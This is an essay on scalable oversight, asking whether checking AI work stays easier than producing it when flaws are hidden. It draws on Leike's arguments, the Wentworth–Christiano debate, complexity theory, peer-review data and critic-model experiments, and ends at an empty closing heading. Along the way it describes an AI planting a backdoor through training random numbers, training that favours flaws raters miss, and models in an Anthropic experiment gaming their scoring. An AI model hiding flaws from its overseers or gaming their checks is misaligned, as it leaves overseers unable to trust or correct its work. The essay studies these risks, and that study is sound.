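# Whether Checking AI Outputs Stays Easier Than Producing Them When Flaws Are Hidden

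## The claim that checking is easier than producing

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when their work is too hard for people to judge unaided. Most of its proposals depend on the premise that judging a piece of work takes less skill or effort than producing it, which researchers shorten to "evaluation is easier than generation." If that is right, people with some AI help can supervise systems that outperform them. The premise is most plausible when flaws are easy to see, and much less obvious when the person checking the work is unlikely to notice them.

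### Training a model on judgements

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers shape its behaviour by rewarding some outputs over others. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. Most commonly, the policy writes two answers to the same request, and a *rater*, a person who scores or compares outputs, picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. They then train the policy through reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error in which the policy answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and each round of training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The whole process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

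The best-known defence of the claim that checking is easier than producing is Jan Leike's 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and has since moved to Anthropic. Training a model on human comparisons of its outputs takes surprisingly little human judgement. According to the essay, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, needed about 50,000 comparisons for about 300,000 rounds of training.

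The *judge* is the person or system whose verdict becomes the reward. It is often a model. A reward model stands in for the raters whose choices it predicts, and in constitutional AI a model compares outputs against a list of written principles. The policy receives only the verdict, so an answer with an error that the judge misses earns the same reward as an answer without it.

Developers could instead have people demonstrate good work for the policy to copy. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) preferred judgements because a demonstrator must already be able to do the task, and a policy that copies demonstrations does not usually end up far better than the demonstrator. With judgements, people only have to recognise a good outcome, and the policy can work out how to reach it. The researchers hoped for results like Move 37, a move by the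 Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that no human would have recommended.

That hope depends on Leike and colleagues' explicit assumption that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They left "easier" fairly open, so it could mean less labour, fewer insights, or lower difficulty in the formal sense that computer scientists use. They also noted that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because anyone can produce an answer but judging it requires knowing the truth. They thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Asking for one helps only if the reader can recognize a bad explanation.

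### Why raters fall behind

In his February 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike drew the problem as two lines on a graph. The difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises as AI improves, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays flat. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross.

His example was a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding bugs, which is why so much published software has them, and a rater who reads thousands of lines of unfamiliar code will approve some broken code. But if a second model reports a possible bug, names the line, and gives an input on which the program goes wrong, the rater can look at that line and try that input. This is the simplest form of AI assistance for raters, and a model that points out flaws for a judge to assess is called a *critic*.

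### The argument in steps

Leike's argument from the premise to a plan for supervising stronger systems runs roughly as follows.

1. Evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, alignment research among them.
2. People with AI assistance therefore have an advantage over an AI generator about as capable as their assistant.
3. So assisted people can supervise the training of a model on tasks they could not judge alone, and models trained in this way can help them judge harder tasks still.

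The third step is *recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. Leike does not expect it to work indefinitely. It has to work for long enough that people can supervise AI systems that do alignment research, and those systems would then help with whatever problems remain.

Step 2 requires more than step 1 establishes. The assistant's task (finding bugs, say) has to be easier than the policy's task of writing the program, and the assistant also has to report the flaws it can detect. But the assistant is also trained on raters' approval. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Daniel Filan worried that this training might produce critiques that merely sound good. People who relied on those critiques would get better at finding more critiques that sound good, and would pass the mistake on to each new assistant. Leike agreed that this was one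 of the main things researchers had to figure out about scalable oversight. He proposed training a model to deceive on purpose, then measuring how much effort it takes to get the deception past the assisted raters. That would show how bad the problem is for a given method, but it gives no reason in advance to expect the problem to be small.

In the 2023 talk, Leike sorted tasks into levels by how much help a person needs to evaluate them. At level one, people can judge the work reliably by themselves, and ordinary RLHF is enough. At level two, they can judge it reliably only with help from an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. At level three, the assistant is trained on level-two tasks, and so on.

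Writing the code base is a level-two task if a person can confirm each reported bug directly. But some bugs only show up under a long, complicated test, which may itself contain mistakes. The person then needs a second assistant to check the test, which makes writing the code base a level-three task. Leike thought that level two alone might be very valuable. In alignment research, it would include all work without flaws that a person could confirm once someone pointed them out.

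Leike acknowledged that knowing when to trust the assistant gets harder at higher levels, because the assistant is doing work that nobody can evaluate directly. A capable system might also become better than its supervisors at telling which level a task belongs to, and learn to behave well only on tasks they can check. Leike said he did not know how to rule this out. He also found it plausible that many tasks belong to no level at all, and hoped that research from the lower levels would produce another way to handle them.

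### Evidence from games, phones and jobs

Leike's evidence that evaluation is easier is appealing partly because it comes from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that the large class of problems known as NP includes many whose solutions are quick to check but slow to find. Sports spectators who could never play professionally can still tell who is winning. Buyers who couldn't build a smartphone can compare two of them, even on fuzzy qualities like how nice they are to hold. Employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. Leike admits that these judgments are imperfect, but he argues that if they were worthless, promotions and firings would be random, and companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

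These examples establish that the premise is often true, but what they can show about AI training is limited because, in each case, the quality that matters eventually becomes visible to the person judging, usually without any effort on their part. In sport the score is public, and someone whose phone dies at noon knows by the afternoon that the battery is poor.

Academic research is a better test, since nothing similar happens there for years, if ever. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. In 2021 the organisers had two independent committees review the same papers, and the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike calls this incredibly high, given that writing a paper takes about a hundred times as much effort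 as reviewing it.

How high the rate of disagreement is depends on the baseline. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who ran the experiment as NeurIPS programme chairs, reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that drew lots would have disagreed on only 35.1%, because NeurIPS rejects most submissions and both would often reject the same paper. The 882 include 118 papers that were withdrawn after the first reviews, which count as agreement. Without them, the rate of disagreement rises to nearly 27%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a simulation based on reviews from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, finds about the same rate of disagreement.

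Leike also cites 94% agreement on which papers deserved a talk or a "spotlight", the conference's two marks of distinction. This figure is almost uninformative because nearly all of the agreement is about papers that neither side picked. One set of committees picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, with only three in common. The overall agreement beats chance by only 8%.

So the signal in peer review is real but modest. A committee can learn something about 1,000 hours of work from twelve hours of reading, and that part of Leike's point holds. He also limits the claim's scope, saying it seems true at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

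### Agreement and correctness

Acceptance at NeurIPS doesn't establish that a paper is correct. Even when two groups of reviewers agree, they can share a blind spot and both be wrong. Disagreement is also ambiguous. When Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the senior reviewers of papers on which two committees had disagreed, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper that could have gone either way, with no real dispute about it. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, one of them as a spotlight, because of flaws considered fatal. Those flaws came to light through review by a second committee, which ordinary submissions don't receive.

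*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) looks for mistakes that peer review missed in 2,500 papers. The researchers built a checker on OpenAI's model GPT-5 and limited it to objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. It flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper in NeurIPS papers from 2021, the year of the two-committee experiment, and 5.9 in those from 2025. The researchers reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). Most were minor, but the checker marked about 31% of the NeurIPS papers as containing at least one mistake that might affect how readers understand or use the results. It probably missed many other mistakes, because it caught only 60% of the 90 errors that the researchers inserted into their own papers.

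This evidence partly weakens and partly supports Leike's position. It counts against treating a reviewer's approval as a sign that the work is correct, although reviewers have other things to assess and few set out to check every formula. But a model found errors that the original reviewers had let through, and people could then confirm most of them, which looks a lot like the assistance he had in mind.

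### Exceptions, and flaws that stay hidden

Leike gives two cases where checking is harder than producing. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is yours. Similarly, it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a block of scrambled data contains one, and cryptography depends on that difficulty.

The most important caveat here is Leike's warning that work built on purpose to fool its evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary work, though judging it might still be easier than producing it. In his hypothetical example, a malicious AI system writes the code for training another model. By controlling only the random numbers used in training, it could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would read the code and see nothing wrong. Leike also concedes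 that where running the code is too dangerous, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

A *hidden flaw* is a flaw that the judge is unlikely to notice, because training favoured it or because someone planted it. Training can favour such flaws without anyone intending it. When raters reliably spot a certain kind of bug, answers containing it lose reward and the policy produces fewer of them. Bugs that raters overlook go unpenalised, and they increase the reward if they also make the answer look tidier or more complete. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper adds that these mistakes probably won't resemble human ones, so a reviewer's experience of how colleagues go wrong may not help much.

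Leike's own essay, in its passage on consumer products, gives the example of nutritional supplements. Buyers cannot tell what is in the pills without expensive laboratory equipment, and the market is often full of products that lack the benefits or the ingredients on the label. Some sellers are presumably dishonest, but even if none were, customers could not see the difference when a seller paid for better ingredients.

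A flaw that one judge misses may be plain to another. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system's high score could partly reflect a tendency to flag too much.

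By comparison, the NeurIPS figures describe a fairly gentle setting. Authors write with reviewers in mind, and some oversell, but most are trying to be right. None has had hundreds of thousands of attempts at the same reviewers with a score after each one, as a policy in training does.

### What Leike has said since

Leike has not withdrawn the premise. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), he repeated that evaluation is easier than generation, "in particular for alignment research". His emphasis had shifted by January 2026, when he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever, mostly because simple changes to training had made recent models behave much better. He also reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard *fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success, and made little progress. The team does not really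 know why, but its best guess is that extra reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers.

The same essay makes explicit a condition that the 2022 argument left mostly in the background. Many current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what models produce, which they still can. Once they can't, Leike writes, the work will feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He proposes stopping short of that point by building an AI researcher of about human level, whose work people in the field can still follow, and having it take on the harder problem. This plan needs checking to stay reliable only for work at roughly the checkers' own level. That is a weaker claim, and easier to believe, than the claim that checking stays easier than producing at every level of ability. Hidden flaws are still a problem for the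 plan, since the errors in those NeurIPS papers were in work that the reviewers could read perfectly well.

An experiment at his company, Anthropic, shows how the balance of effort is changing. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a research problem scored by a single number. Two people had worked on it for seven days and scored 0.23 out of 1. The models reached 0.97 after five more days, at about $22 per hour of model research. A few of their entries gamed the set-up. For instance, in a task to predict whether code was correct, one model found that it could run the code against some tests and read off the answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

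Anthropic concluded that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. This is compatible with Leike's premise. He compares 1,000 human hours to write a paper with 12 to review it. When models write the paper, the human hours spent writing drop towards zero, but the hours spent reviewing stay the same. Reviewing a paper may still be far less work than writing one, but reviewers' time would limit how much of the research anyone could safely use.

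## What is being compared: finding an answer, recognising one, and ruling out flaws

Of Leike's examples, the class of problems called NP has the most mathematics behind it, and other researchers on scalable oversight also appeal to it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, cites a motivation from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require: "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one." Complexity theorists conjecture something narrower, and part of their theory suggests the opposite.

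### Answers with short certificates

A sudoku takes a long time to solve and very little time to check, as Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Complexity theorists make this precise with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, call this proof a certificate. In their definition, a problem L is in NP if there are a polynomial p and a polynomial-time checking program M such that, for every input x,

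x ∈ L ⇔ there is some u of length p(|x|) with M(x, u) = 1.

Here x is the question, |x| is its length, and u is the certificate. Suppose a salesperson asks whether any round trip through 50 cities is shorter than 3,000 kilometres. If the answer is yes, a trip that short is the certificate, and anyone can check it by adding up its 50 distances. Finding one by trying every trip would take far too long, because the number of trips has 63 digits.

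Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem quickly needs no certificate. Whether NP contains any other problems is an open question. If it does (P ≠ NP), some problems with quickly checkable answers cannot be solved quickly. Other problems in NP, such as deciding whether a road network connects two towns, are quick both to solve and to check.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave open how much of the work people care about has quickly checkable answers, because NP includes only problems that do. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, says that P ≠ NP makes checking easier than solving among the problems where checking is easy, which he calls "a less impressive claim". A proof may be getting closer. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have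 both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that researchers had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. But scalable oversight requires the tasks people give to AI to resemble the problems in NP, and no theorem about NP can establish that they do.

### When the claim is that nothing is wrong

Someone who approves a program as free of bugs is making a different sort of claim from "here is a trip under 3,000 kilometres." The claim is that no input makes the program misbehave. The class for claims like this is coNP, and its definition changes only one phrase:

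x ∈ L ⇔ for every u of length p(|x|), M(x, u) = 1.

A standard example is the tautology, a logical formula that is true under every assignment of true or false to its variables. One assignment that makes a formula false proves that it isn't a tautology. The obvious way to prove that it is one is to try every assignment, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Some tautologies have short proofs, but most researchers believe that others have none. In *Proof complexity*, Arora and Barak (2009) give the equivalent conjecture for formulas that no assignment makes true. This conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, is stronger than P ≠ NP.

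Arora and Barak describe a mistake that students make when they look for a quick test for formulas that no assignment makes true. The students propose to guess one assignment and accept the formula if that assignment fails. This test accepts every formula it should, but it also accepts many that another assignment would make true. A reviewer who tries a few inputs, sees nothing go wrong and declares the program free of bugs is making the same mistake.

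Everyday examples of easy checking often leave out the work of ruling out hidden flaws. Wei points out that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while checking that it works takes very little time. This is true of what a visitor can see, but browsing the site can't establish that it never leaks a private message. *The verification asymmetry* (hsaghir, 2026) makes the same contrast for computer security, where attackers ask whether a bug exists and defenders ask whether all the bugs are gone. Its main example is a vulnerability in the operating system OpenBSD that went undiscovered for 27 years until an Anthropic model found it in 2026.

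Many programs have manageable proofs of correctness, and a buyer can insist on getting one with the work, so the same post goes too far in saying that nobody can answer the defenders' question. The conjecture about coNP implies only that such proofs won't always be short.

Both definitions also assume a checking program M that everyone accepts, but nobody has such a program for much of what people ask of AI. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to write software, argues that any verifier is only a proxy for what the user intended, partly because users never fully spell out their intentions. When a request is as loose as "make this page nicer to use," it is hard to define a correct answer, even before considering how much computation it takes to find or check one.

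### The halting example

Wentworth gives an example of a task where producing an answer is easy but checking one is impossible in general. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. A program that prints one word and then stops is enough. Checking an answer means determining whether a given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

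The comparison is a little uneven, because the producer needs only one program and can pick a trivial one, while Turing's checker has to handle every program. One commenter under Wentworth's post noted that a crude rule like "accept anything without loops or recursive calls" is enough to approve the trivial programs. Another objected that "generate" had changed its meaning. In an NP problem, somebody else sets the question and the producer looks for the answer, but in the halting example the producer can invent a question whose answer it already knows. Both objections are right, and they limit what the example shows. It leaves the conjecture about NP untouched, as Wentworth intended, but it does refute the slogan as a fully general claim, because it is easy to write a program that halts and no checker can reliably tell whether an arbitrary program does.

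Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, replied that Wentworth could have made the point with a pile of sand. Someone who wants a pile more than six inches tall can easily make a twelve-inch one. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if Christiano asked for a program that halts and got one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, he would send it back.

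This is a good reply to the halting example, because it shows that a checker doesn't need to solve the general problem. The checker accepts only work that clearly passes, and the producer can often aim for that without giving up much. Sometimes the producer has to give up more, for instance when the fastest program for a job is also a confusing one. The more serious limit is that a checker sends back only work that seems unclear, so it will accept a program that seems clear but isn't.

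Wentworth's answer addressed that case. He argued that checking is hard because an adversary, possibly an implicit one, looks for cases that will fool the checker, so "try again" gives the adversary another attempt. He also thought that everyday experience was a biased sample, since people tend to outsource the tasks whose results they can check. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He wrote that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence.

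Christiano answered that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either. Wentworth's underlying point still holds, because it was about how much a reviewer's approval guarantees.

He accepted that checkers miss a lot of fraud, but said that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching it. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm an undetected flaw does. An employer who catches one fraud in ten can fire the culprit and deter some of the others, but a laboratory that overlooks a backdoor in the code that trains its next model may not get another chance to catch it.

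Christiano then agreed that telling whether code has a security problem is extremely hard, but said that confirming a correct report of one is quite easy in practice, and that AI systems can write the reports. As a convincing counterexample, he asked for software with a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after being shown it. Wentworth replied that if such cases existed, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately confusing code. He also cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people can't always recognise a bad argument, even when a lawyer points out the problem.

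Christiano's response makes the dispute easier to test. Some flaws are harder to confirm than others, so researchers can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, or try to build them. In software, someone who finds a flaw can prove it by breaking into the system, even if nobody can follow their reasoning. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

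Wentworth is right about flaws that nobody has reported, since you can't tell from a list of known flaws how many are missing. His argument is weaker against Christiano's actual challenge. If people often failed to confirm correct reports, we would see many unresolved disputes. The jury example doesn't help much because juries might also go wrong by misunderstanding or ignoring their instructions, as a commenter pointed out. So for software, Christiano has the better case that confirming is usually easy, though a few contest entries are a small sample.

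This doesn't settle when to stop looking. Another commenter described a loop in which an AI system reports a problem, people fix it, and the system reports the next one. Each round improves the program, but no one ever learns that the last problem is gone. If the reports stop, that is reassuring only to the extent that the system would have found and reported any remaining flaw.

Wentworth later centred *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) on this disagreement. His best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth writes that if he believed this too, he would conclude that delegation is viable in some deep and general sense, and most of his other views about AI would resemble Christiano's.

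### What the producer knows

One of the commenters offered a better example than halting: multiplying two prime numbers. Someone picks 83 and 97 and announces that 8,051 is the product of exactly two primes. A stranger who wants to check this has to look for the factors, which takes a few minutes by hand. With a 600-digit product, the multiplication still takes a computer a fraction of a second, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover well-chosen factors in any practical amount of time. (Nobody has proved that no such method exists.)

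The producer's advantage is that it knows the two factors. If it reveals them, the checker can quickly multiply them together and confirm that each is prime. If the producer cheats by multiplying three primes, revealing those factors would prove the cheating just as quickly, but a checker who sees only the product can't tell whether it has two prime factors or three. This obstacle differs from the one in coNP, where a short proof that nothing is wrong may not exist. Here a short proof exists either way, but the checker doesn't have it. Cryptographic methods for hiding behaviour inside AI models rely on a similar gap in knowledge.

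A checker who can do the whole task can also ignore the submission and solve the problem independently. For a yes-or-no question, checking therefore never has to be harder than solving. This doesn't help supervisors who can't do the task. It also works less well for programs, because a checker who writes a second program has something safe to use but still doesn't know whether the first one is sound.

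Producers have an advantage even when they keep no secrets, because they can stay within methods they understand, while a checker has to assess whatever methods the producer used. A programmer who finds parallel code confusing can write code that does one thing at a time, but a reviewer with the same weakness may have to check hundreds of lines of parallel code. Similarly, it is easy to write harmless HTML, the code behind web pages, but hard to tell whether a stranger's HTML is harmless, so many websites let users submit only a simpler format, such as Markdown.

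### Planting, finding and confirming

Much of the argument between Wentworth and Christiano comes from using the word "verification" for tasks that take very different amounts of effort. The *finding effort* is the effort a checker needs to locate a flaw when nobody has pointed to it. The *confirming effort* is the effort a checker needs to decide whether an alleged flaw is real. The *planting effort* is the effort the producer needs to include a flaw that passes the check. When training favours a flaw, nobody plants it on purpose, and the planting effort is the training it took to produce the flaw.

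Suppose someone changes one line of a 10,000-line program, turning a "less than" into a "less than or equal to". Planting this flaw takes one edit and some thought about where it will look natural. A reviewer who has time to read 1,000 randomly chosen lines has a 10% chance of reaching the altered one. A reviewer who keeps reading in random order until they find it will read about 5,000 lines on average. But if someone points out the line, the reviewer needs to examine only that line.

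These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the flaw on sight. If that happens only half the time, the 10% falls to 5%. Real reviewers can improve on random reading by starting with the code that handles passwords or money, although a producer can anticipate this. Some flaws depend on two lines that are each harmless alone. A random sample of 1,000 lines contains both about 1% of the time, and the program has about 50 million pairs of lines. Once the pair is found, confirming the flaw still means working out how just those two lines interact.

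A random sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 lines would miss a single planted faulty line nine times out of ten, but it is very good at detecting careless work. If 100 lines are faulty, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 1 in 40,000. This helps to explain why checking seems so easy in ordinary life, where employers and customers mostly want to know whether work is good overall, and a brief look can often settle that.

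Leike's example of the reported bug is about confirming a flaw that someone has already found. His point holds for the altered line too, but the reviewer still needs someone to report it. Critics are meant to make flaws easier to find, and experiments are needed to measure how far they succeed.

### The position of the interior

Christiano thought that when work is hard to verify, this is almost entirely because of the "position of the interior". An attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw in one place, while the defender has to spread the same effort over every place a flaw could be. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2004) uses the phrase in *Security Notes from All Over* for counterterrorism, where a country has to guard its aircraft, ports and mail, while a terrorist needs only one weak spot.

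Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) quantifies the imbalance between attacker and defender using a hypothetical program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year, and Brian, the defender, for ten million. In a year, Paddy finds about one bug. Anderson says Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but his assumptions give Brian only about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which strengthens his point. Someone who plants a flaw has a further advantage over Paddy because they already know where it is.

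Anderson also considered two ways to reduce how much a defender has to check. A single fix can sometimes remove a whole family of bugs, as when a new compiler prevents a common memory error. Designers can also make the security-critical part of a system small enough for people to find all the bugs in it, although he doubted that software companies would do this soon, since it would make applications harder to develop.

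Sometimes the checker can gain the attacker's advantage of needing to find only one weak point. Schneier's example is Ben Gurion Airport in Israel, where screeners ask passengers connected questions, such as where they are going, whom they know there and how they met. A passenger with a false story must be ready to defend all of it, while the screener can pursue one line of questioning until the memorised answers run out. The theory is that the screener will then notice a change in the passenger's manner. An overseer who can question an AI system about any part of its work might gain a similar advantage, but only if made-up answers look different from honest ones.

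Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to the idea that defenders have to be perfect. When defenders monitor their systems and respond to break-ins, the attacker is the one who has to avoid every mistake. This supports Christiano's view that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough, at least when the fraud continues. If each planted flaw has an independent 10% chance of discovery, a producer who plants 20 of them has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. But a producer who plants a single flaw where it does the most damage has only a 10% chance of being caught. The 88% figure is too high if all 20 flaws exploit the same blind spot, because a reviewer who misses one will probably miss the rest.

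### Average and worst cases

How well a checker does therefore depends on who or what chooses the flaws. *Average-case* checking concerns how often the checker is right about the work that usually arrives. *Worst-case* checking concerns whether the checker would be right about every piece of work a producer could submit. Suppose bugs come in ten equally common kinds and a reviewer recognises nine of them. The reviewer catches 90% of ordinary bugs, but none from a producer who uses only the tenth kind.

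*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) splits a checker's task into two requirements, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a helpful producer can write correct solutions that the checker accepts. Soundness means that the checker rejects every incorrect solution from any adversarial producer in the same model class as the helpful one. A checker that approves everything can be complete but very unsound, because it accepts incorrect solutions along with correct ones.

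Results from complexity theory are mostly about worst cases, so both sides should be careful with them. P ≠ NP would mean that certain problems have no quick method that works on every input, but inputs that come up in practice may be easier. Arora and Barak describe a polynomial-time method for the salesperson's problem that finds trips within 1% of the shortest when the cities are points on a flat map. Likewise, Turing's theorem leaves open how hard it is to tell whether a typical program halts.

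The peer-review figures from NeurIPS, by contrast, come from real submissions, so they measure something close to the average case, as do most tests of AI reviewers on ordinary mistakes. A catch rate from such a test applies to the mix of flaws in that test. A producer that changes the mix, deliberately or through training, can lower the rate even if the checker gets no worse.

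## How a critic turns finding a flaw into confirming one

The single altered line in a 10,000-line program is hard to find but easy to confirm. The optimists' main reply to hidden flaws is to split these tasks between a critic, which searches the program, and a rater, who only has to decide whether each problem the critic reports is real.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The task was to write a function that opens only files in the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether a file's path began with the characters "/safedir". A critic pointed out that a similarly named folder would pass this check. Many raters wouldn't think of that, but after reading it they can confirm it with a made-up path such as "/safedir-private/passwords", which the function would accept. In the same critique, the critic also complained about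 how the code opened files and printed error messages, and exaggerated how serious those problems were, so the rater also has to judge how much they matter.

### How to train a critic

The simplest method is to train the critic to imitate people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to summarise one aspect of a story or article, to list the flaws in summaries that a model had written, and to say whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. They trained a single model on all these examples, and it could write a summary, criticise it, and estimate how helpful each critique would be.

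McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning instead. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code, and they trained it in much the same way as ChatGPT:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The current critic writes several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractor rates the critiques, noting whether each one caught the inserted bug, missed anything else serious, or invented a problem.
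4. The contractors' overall ratings train a reward model, which then supplies the reward for the critic's reinforcement learning.

Knowing which bug was inserted lets a contractor check whether a critique found it. Without a known bug, rating critiques is hard for the same reason as rating code, since a contractor may be unable to judge an obscure complaint and may not notice what a critique has left out. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and that critics trained only on such code did much worse in automated tests. To keep the bugs subtle, they asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, though they didn't strictly enforce this.

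### Results with human raters

Saunders and colleagues tested their critic on summaries written by the model, summaries people had written as well as they could, and summaries in which people had deliberately hidden a serious flaw. Three raters worked with the critic's help, one on each kind, and three worked without it. Those with help saw up to eight critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

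The raters with help reported about 50% more flaws, without taking much longer. On the model's own summaries, they found something wrong 78% of the time, compared with 54% for raters without help. Most of the extra flaws were minor.

Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. But a rater who reads eight complaints might also accept some bad ones, so the researchers asked the people who had hidden the flaws to check the raters' reports. The share that were valid barely changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. The number of valid reports per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help, but these figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

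In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called this a surprisingly strong result, given that the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. He also suggested that the result may be explained by raters not being very careful. A critic that makes up for carelessness is useful, but scalable oversight needs critics that help with work even careful people can't judge. Even with the critic, raters missed the hidden flaw more than half the time, on a task that takes a person about ten minutes at most.

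The paper's appendix describes an earlier, less encouraging attempt to help raters choose the better of two summaries, which is the judgement RLHF uses. The researchers treated the verdict of five unassisted people as the truth. Critiques written by people made a single rater more accurate, but any improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers then switched to counting flaws, so the 50% figure shows that raters listed more flaws and is only indirect evidence that they reached better verdicts.

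The researchers also found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. Optimists need this trend to hold, but the researchers said they had no strong reason to think it was fundamental and didn't know whether it would continue if reinforcement learning trained both the writer and the critic.

Two years later, CriticGPT did better on a harder task. It caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than human contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, other contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors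 working alone, and their reviews had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down this much 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had picked out, and the second raters had read its critiques. Still, most of these answers weren't code, so what the critic had learned carried over to other kinds of work.

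The critic failed the test with the clearest ground truth. For hard programming-contest problems, the researchers paired a solution that passed the official tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code, and the critic's critiques didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspected an imbalance in computation, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, while the critic had one attempt at finding the flaw. If they are right, a critic may need about as much computation to find flaws as the model it checks uses to find solutions, even when each flaw is easy to confirm.

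Today's models are much stronger, and the evidence from peer review is mostly favorable. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and some confirmed problems that no human reviewer had raised. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and reviewers in a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. But 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

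### Proposing errors and validating them

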